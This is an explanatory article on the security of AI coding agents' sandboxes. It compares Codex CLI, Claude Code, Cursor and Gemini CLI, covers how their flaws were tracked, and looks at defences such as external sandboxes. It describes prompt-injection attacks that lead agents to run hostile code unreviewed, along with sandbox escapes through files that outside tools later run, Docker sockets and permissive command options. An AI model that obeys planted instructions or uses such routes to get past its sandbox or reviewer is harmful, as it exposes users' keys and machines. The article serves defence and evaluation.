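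The team confirmed only one fix by running Codex versions from before and after it. In version 0.135.0, a local Codex service accepted a connection request marked as coming from a web page, and in 0.136.0 it refused the same request. The test showed that the earlier version lacked a check, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack.

The count is also too low. OpenAI fixed the stop-parsing and file-system monitor flaws in version 0.131.0, midway through the period Backslash studied. Backslash's table lists two other fixes for that version but not these. The filter may have missed them because its published keywords include neither "Git" nor "PowerShell", or the release notes may not have mentioned them. An ordinary user reading the same notes would have been unlikely to notice these two flaws, which later received high severity scores.

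Other vendors fill some of these gaps with their own entries. Aikido labels an entry "Pre-CVE" when no CVE exists. One such entry covers a fix in 0.139.0 that stops sandboxed commands from bypassing a network proxy. Aikido lists only 0.137.0 and 0.138.0 as affected, while Rapoport treats every version before 0.139.0 as lacking the full protection.

Severity ratings can be just as uncertain. Aikido's *@openai/codex is vulnerable to Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource* covers the lack of protection for `.git` on Linux before 0.81.0 and rates the risk as low. That seems too low, since GitPwned also depended on a write to `.git`.

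### What a scanner would have missed

Suppose a company has Codex CLI 0.80.0 on its laptops in early 2026 and checks them with a scanner that relies on CVEs. On 4 February, OpenAI fixes the `git show` flaw in version 0.95.0. The scanner still reports no known flaws in 0.80.0, because every CVE then public for Codex CLI affects only version 0.38.0 or earlier.

The result is the same for the 166 days until Pillar Security publishes its account on 20 July, and publication does not change it because the flaw still has no CVE. Daniel Vaughan's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026) described a CVE as pending on 28 July, but none seems to have followed.

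Ana's scanner gives its first warning after 1 September, when OpenAI publishes the CVEs for the stop-parsing and file-system monitor flaws. If the company then updates to 0.131.0, it also gets the `git show` fix without knowing it needed it.

A scanner using Mend's database might have done better, but how much better is unclear. Mend dates its entry 4 February and last updated it on 21 July, the day after Pillar's publication. The entry mentions a bounty that OpenAI did not pay until 17 February, so at least part of the text was written after the entry's date. Mend may have used the date of the fix.

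OpenAI's code change was public from the start, under a title about "unsafe auto-approval of git commands". An attacker could read it to see which options OpenAI had begun to reject, then try them against older versions. Vendors often withhold details of a flaw so that users can update before attackers learn how it works, but a short advisory telling users to install 0.95.0 would have given attackers little extra help here.

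The flaw also appears to meet OpenAI's criteria for a CVE. An outside researcher reported it, the affected program runs on users' machines, and, according to Fogel, OpenAI confirmed its high severity score. The same is true of Overpatch, except for the score. The word "generally" in the policy allows exceptions, but OpenAI has not publicly explained them.

### Evidence of real attacks

Nobody appears to have publicly reported an attack on users through any of the flaws in the table. In the CVE records, CISA lists exploitation as "poc" (only a public demonstration) for the apply_patch symlink, `CODEX_HOME` and file-system monitor flaws, and as "none" for the ripgrep, working-directory, stop-parsing and Git filter flaws. According to OpenCVE, the file-system monitor flaw is also not in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

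CISA made most of these assessments within two days of publication, so they cover little of what happened afterwards. By February 2026, an exploit database listed a working public demonstration of the working-directory flaw, but CISA's field was still "none".

Some databases also show an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, which is not a record of observed attacks. The `CODEX_HOME` flaw scored about 6.6% in October 2026, and the working-directory flaw scored less than 0.1% in May.

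The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. CISA's catalogue includes only flaws with CVE numbers, so it cannot list GitPwned, Overpatch or Heapjack. An attack through Codex would also be hard to recognise, because the harmful command would come from a program that runs many commands for the developer every day. If someone used a stolen key months later, its owner might never connect the theft with a repository opened in Codex.

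Security companies regularly search public packages and repositories for malicious code, so they would probably have noticed a large, careless campaign, but an attack on a few chosen developers could easily have gone unnoticed. Companies that kept Codex's logs can search them for unexpected changes to `.git/config`, shell startup scripts or Codex's own settings, but the logs may have no record of programs that a flaw allowed to start outside the sandbox.

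## Codex compared with agents that start from command lists

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. The operating system limits what a command can reach, and Codex asks the user for approval when a command needs more access. Other coding agents began with an allowlist-first design, which relies mainly on rules that determine which commands run immediately and which need the user's approval. Their sandbox is optional, or the developers added it later.

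A rule in a command list controls whether a command starts, but doesn't limit what it does once it is running. If a user lets an agent run a project's tests without asking, the rule allows whatever code the test files contain at the time. A sandbox lets almost any command start, including commands nobody anticipated, and limits the damage they can do.

In the UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, students have to look for a counterexample to the belief that a newly installed agent is confined to their project. Codex's default settings do confine file writes to the project, but Claude Code's do not.

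The two designs have become more similar. Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI all now offer a sandbox. Codex had a built-in list of safe commands until August 2026, and it still accepts users' own rules.

### Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI

Claude Code is the closest of the three to an allowlist-first design. According to Claude Code Docs, its sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, commands go through the usual permission rules unless the user chooses auto-allow mode, which can run sandboxed commands without asking. On Windows, the sandbox works only when Claude Code runs in WSL2.

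Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, combines an allowlist, a sandbox and a model that reviews commands. Its recommended default since 29 May 2026 is Auto-review mode, which is separate from Codex's option of the same name. In this mode, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and the rest go to a classifier, a small model used to decide whether they can run. Users can instead choose Allowlist mode, which has no classifier and makes the sandbox optional, or Run Everything, which has neither.

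Cursor had earlier tried to replace its command allowlist. According to a reply in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, Cursor was supposed to rely on file and network limits instead of approval for each command. A user objected that they still needed to control when the agent asked for approval, with or without a sandbox. OpenAI disappointed users who wanted the same control when it retired the `untrusted` policy.

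Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has the widest choice of sandboxes. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes Seatbelt on macOS, containers on several systems, and gVisor on Linux, which puts a substitute kernel between a container and the real one. The user turns on a sandbox with a command-line option, an environment variable or a setting. On Windows, it uses integrity labels, which OpenAI had rejected for Codex. The labels stay on the files after the session ends. Google also describes a separate sandbox for individual tools and explains how to turn it off, which suggests it is on by default.

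| | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands by default | On | Off | On where possible, in Auto-review mode | The user selects one |
| What sandboxed commands can read | Most of the machine | Most of the machine | Most of the machine | Most of the machine, with Seatbelt |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Off | Allowed hosts, from a list that starts empty | A built-in list of common developer sites | Open, with Seatbelt |

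The last row matters most for the theft of secrets, because all four sandboxes let commands read many files outside the project. Under Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile, a command cannot change files outside the project, but it can read a private key and send it anywhere. Cursor's list of permitted sites includes GitHub and Google's cloud services, where an attacker can open an account and receive uploads. Since October 2026, Cursor users have been able to limit both sandboxed commands and the agent's own file searches to reading the workspace.

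Cursor also lets a project supply its own sandbox settings, which take priority over the user's. A repository can therefore loosen the sandbox meant to contain it, within the limits of administrators' policies and Cursor's fixed rules. Codex has a similar weakness, because a trusted project's configuration can change the sandbox mode.

### What each sandbox leaves out

Claude Code sandboxes shell commands and the programs they start, but its built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. A user who blocks sandboxed commands from reading a password file needs a separate rule to stop the Read tool from opening it. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool either.

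Codex, by contrast, has run file edits in the sandbox since version 0.12.0. This is the clearest difference in coverage.

Codex and Claude Code both leave MCP servers outside their sandboxes. According to OpenAI, Codex's permission profiles apply to commands, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have their own controls. OpenAI did this deliberately, because MCP servers are often meant to reach things the sandbox would block, such as a company's issue tracker. Claude Code starts local MCP servers, hooks, language servers and its status line program with the user's full access. Add-ons called mods run inside Claude Code, so the sandbox doesn't restrict them.

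Vaughan (2026) explains in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* that Codex also runs hooks outside the sandbox, with the permissions of the Codex process. Some teams use hooks to enforce their own rules, for example by rejecting certain commands before they run. Like command lists in every agent, these hooks can be bypassed. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes them as a guardrail and not a complete boundary, since Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

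Each agent also gives commands a way out of its sandbox. Claude Code can ask to rerun a command without the sandbox, although a strict mode turns this off. Cursor's agent can rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox if the classifier approves. Gemini CLI has a narrower option that lets the user grant a command access to particular folders or to the network for a single run. This is safer than removing the sandbox, because a command that needs one more folder doesn't also get access to the user's private keys.

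### Four errors under both designs

The table shows how four kinds of error from Codex's history would affect both designs. The middle columns cover Codex with its sandbox on and an allowlist-first agent with no sandbox.

| Error | Codex with its sandbox | Allowlist-first agent without a sandbox | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed command has an option that writes a file | The command can write only in the writable folders, if it runs in the sandbox | The command can change any file that the user can change | Whether a match with the list also removes the sandbox |
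| An edit goes through a symlink to a file outside the project | The operating system blocks the write | The write succeeds unless the agent's own check catches it | Whether edits run in the sandbox and the boundary is right |
| Project settings start a program at launch | The program runs with the user's full rights | The program runs with the user's full rights | Which settings the agent accepts, and what it asks first |
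| Confined code sends a request to a privileged helper | The helper can act outside the sandbox | The code needs no helper, because nothing confines it | Whether the code can reach the helper, and how the helper checks requests |

The sandbox can limit the harm from a wrongly listed command only if the command runs inside it. Codex runs commands that match a user's own "allow" rule outside the sandbox, and Cursor said in May 2026 that its allowlist works the same way. In either product, an overly broad rule therefore removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox for the commands it matches.

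In Claude Code, permission rules determine which commands need a prompt, and a separate setting, `excludedCommands`, lists those that run outside the sandbox. A user can therefore stop the prompts for `git show` and still run it in the sandbox. This design is better than Codex's, but only for people who have turned on Claude Code's sandbox.

Codex relies on the operating system to check symlinks. Claude Code's editing tools don't get this protection even when its sandbox is on, so Anthropic's code has to work out where a link leads. Codex loses this advantage if it gives the operating system the wrong boundary, as it did in Overpatch.

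Neither design restricts a program that the agent starts from project settings, such as the MCP server that Datadog Security Labs saw Codex start before the first prompt. Starting the program this way gives a rule or sandbox no command to check, so the trust prompt is the main protection in both.

A sandbox creates a new kind of flaw only when it uses a privileged helper, as in Heapjack. The sandbox is still justified, because without one the attacker's code would have had the user's rights from the start. An approval prompt might have stopped that code before it ran, if the command wasn't on the allowed list and the user read the request carefully.

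All four cases involve files and programs on the developer's machine, which favours the sandbox. Rules about commands are more useful when the harm would happen elsewhere. For example, if the sandbox lets an agent connect to a company's cloud account, it can't distinguish a command that lists servers from one that deletes them. Cursor suggests an instruction requiring approval for every command for Amazon's cloud, and Codex users can write a rule that does much the same.

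Such a rule protects against an agent's mistakes better than against hostile code, which could contact the same service from a script with a harmless-looking name. It also helps inside the project, where a sandbox normally permits deletion. Cursor separately requires approval before the agent deletes files. In Codex, the main remedy for a careless deletion is to restore the files from Git.

### Files that trusted tools run later

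In July 2026, Pillar Security published a week-long series of articles about seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's agent-based development environment. In most cases, the agent wrote a file it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents, so the agent itself did not break the sandbox.

| Product | What went wrong | Status according to Pillar |
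|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent changed the project's copy of the Python interpreter, and Cursor's Python extension ran it | Fixed |
| Cursor | The agent put Git settings in a folder not called `.git`, and Cursor's Git extension obeyed them | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent wrote a hook into the project's settings, and Cursor ran it | Fixed in 3.0.0 as CVE-2026-48124 |
| Antigravity | The agent wrote a task for the editor, which ran it later | Google lowered the severity |
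| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed whatever its list of bans did not mention | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Codex | The safe-command list accepted `git show` with an option that writes a file | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

In each of the first four rows, the sandbox correctly lets the agent write a file, and a program outside the sandbox then acts on it. For example, an editor looks for a Python interpreter to offer suggestions, or runs Git to mark changed files. These features are older than coding agents, and their developers assumed that a person had written or at least chosen the project's files. An agent that follows a planted instruction can write those files too.

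The Docker flaw resembles Heapjack more closely. Docker runs containers through a background service with wide access to the machine. Other programs send requests to this service through a socket, a channel that appears as a file. A sandboxed command that can reach the socket can use the service to do what the sandbox forbids. Pillar lists the flaw as fixed but gives only one advisory number for products from three companies, so it is unclear whether all three changed their software. OpenAI now lets users allow or deny particular sockets, and advises them to use the feature sparingly.

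Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity flaws because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither. Google is right that these conditions make the flaws harder to exploit, but developers open unfamiliar repositories every day, and containing prompt injection is one of the main reasons to have a sandbox.

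An agent's developers can make the most dangerous files read-only, as OpenAI did with `.git` and `.codex`. Cursor protects its own configuration, Git's settings and hooks, and `.vscode`, the folder where Visual Studio Code keeps tasks. OpenAI's list of protected folders doesn't include `.vscode`, so a Codex user who works in that editor would need a custom permission profile to protect it. One of OpenAI's sample profiles protects `.devcontainer`, which contains the instructions an editor uses to build a container for the project.

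Lists of protected files can miss an entry, just as lists of dangerous options can. The Git flaw in Cursor got past rules that relied on a folder's name. Some files also have to stay writable for the agent to be useful. It has to edit build scripts and tests, and change a Python environment to install a library.

OpenAI acknowledges this limit and warns users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package-manager hooks and shared folders as sensitive, because other tools or people may run those files outside the sandbox. Suppose Codex edits a test in Ana's project after reading a planted instruction. The sandbox confines the test when Codex runs it, but if Ana later runs it in her own terminal, it has her full permissions and network access, even though nothing in Codex has failed.

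The sandbox still stops a planted command from stealing a key immediately, and the delay gives Ana a chance to read the changes before she runs them. Her review is therefore part of the protection, even if she never sees an approval prompt. Pillar goes further and argues that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems never had a real sandbox. That is too strong, because by this standard no agent that writes code for people to run could have one.

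Pillar proposes recording which files an agent wrote and when a program outside the sandbox runs one of them. Pillar's own product does this, so the company has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The proposal still addresses a real gap, since an agent's own logs would record the edit to Ana's test but not what happened when she ran it. Pillar also recommends requiring approval when an agent creates or changes files that other tools run automatically. This would cause far fewer prompts than asking about every command, although build scripts and tests change too often for the requirement to cover them all.

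### When a model approves the command

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can all use a model to decide whether an action needs a person's approval. In 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, tested Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI 0.142.4 in Auto-review mode with GPT-5.5. In auto mode, Claude Code runs commands that a classifier labels safe and asks the user about others.

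The testers added misleading text and a harmful program to a copy of an open-source library, then asked each agent to check the library's security. Both agents ran the program without asking for approval. The testers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed that the planted files seemed out of place but ran the program anyway. The institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate. Codex has since moved to a newer default model.

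The same result may have had different consequences in the two agents. If Codex ran the program inside its sandbox, Auto-review did not check it, but the sandbox's limits still applied. The institute did not report whether Codex did so, and it did not attempt a sandbox escape. It used Claude Code without custom configuration, so the program presumably ran without a sandbox and with all the rights of the account that started it.

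The test is therefore good evidence that model judgement alone does not stop hostile code from running, but weaker evidence about how much harm that code could do in Codex. The institute answers that code running inside a sandbox can search the sandbox for flaws, and cites two in Claude Code's. Codex's history supports this concern, and the version in the test was old enough to have the Overpatch flaw.

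The institute recommends against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Taken literally, that rules out most uses of coding agents, since nearly every project includes other people's libraries. The institute also doubts that more approval prompts would help, because tired or inexperienced people would approve the same program. Both companies' vulnerability policies exclude this kind of attack, so the sandbox or the user has to limit the damage.

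### Enforcement outside the agent

Another option is to run the sandbox outside the agent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes in which Codex, Claude Code or another agent runs on the user's Mac but sends its commands to a separate Linux system. That system can access only the folders and network hosts the user has allowed. Willison thinks the model reviewers in Claude Code and Codex seem to work well, but wants protection that doesn't depend on a model judging each action correctly. Such protection matters more with smaller models, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick.

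This design would have limited the damage from several of Codex's flaws. If the model had chosen Ana's home directory as a command's working directory, the command could not have reached it, because the separate system contains only what she shared. For the same reason, a symlink to her shell's startup script would not have reached the script. A mistake in Codex's own calculation of the boundary would have mattered much less.

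Willison's design would not necessarily have contained the startup flaws, because the agent stays on the Mac and any MCP servers and hooks it starts from project settings may run there too. Docker's product puts the whole agent inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which would confine those programs as well. Willison considered running the agent inside the sandbox but wanted to prevent it from changing itself or its immediate surroundings. Users who mainly fear hostile project settings would do better with the agent inside the sandbox.

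Docker's sandbox runs the agent in a virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier than limits on an ordinary process, but Docker's claim that it leaves "no path back to the host" is too broad. Docker's security documentation lists connections to the host, including an optional folder of agent skills that the sandbox can write to. Docker also turns off the agent's approval prompts by default because it relies on the sandbox for safety. If Ana gives the sandbox write access to her project folder, the altered test still reaches her, and she can still run it with her full rights. If the agent worked on a separate copy of the project, she would have a clearer point at which to review its changes.

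External sandboxes can also protect credentials better than limits on reading files can. In Willison's prototypes, a proxy adds the secret key to each permitted request after it leaves the sandbox, so commands can use a service without holding the key. Docker does something similar for SSH keys by forwarding requests to sign data. An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse these services during the session, but cannot copy the key and use it later.

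The costs are mostly practical:

- A Linux sandbox can't run tools that exist only for macOS or Windows, such as those for building an iPhone app.
- Users may have to install their compilers and other tools again. Google warns that commands may be missing from Gemini CLI's containers and that programs with windows may not work.
- The agent loses some of the user's setup. Docker notes that its sandboxes ignore personal settings on the host and load only those in the project.
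- The sandbox needs correct configuration too. If Gemini CLI itself runs in a container and starts its sandbox through Docker, it needs access to Docker's socket on the host, the same kind of channel that Pillar found agents could misuse.

These drawbacks are much of the reason for building limits into the agent. Codex turns on its sandbox automatically and works with the tools already on the machine, so people who have never heard of sandboxes get some protection. OpenAI says it also wants routine work to proceed without interruption and riskier actions to stop for review. A built-in sandbox can support this because the agent can detect when a command has hit a limit and request the specific access that command needs. If a virtual machine simply refuses a connection, the user has to find out why the build failed.

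The agents' developers use stronger isolation on computers they control. Codex's cloud version runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and removes the user's secrets before the agent starts. Cursor gives each cloud agent its own machine and never asks for approval there. Anthropic runs code from its Claude.ai chat service in gVisor, according to a May 2026 blog post by Willison, but relies on the operating system's sandbox for Claude Code on a user's computer. Stronger isolation is much easier to provide on the companies' own computers because they don't have to fit a developer's existing tools into it.

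Developers can combine the two approaches. OpenAI publishes a sample development container with a firewall and Bubblewrap, so Codex can run its own sandbox inside it if the container grants the necessary permissions. A command that escaped Codex's sandbox would still have to escape the container to reach Ana's other projects. OpenAI recommends relying on the container alone only for trusted repositories.
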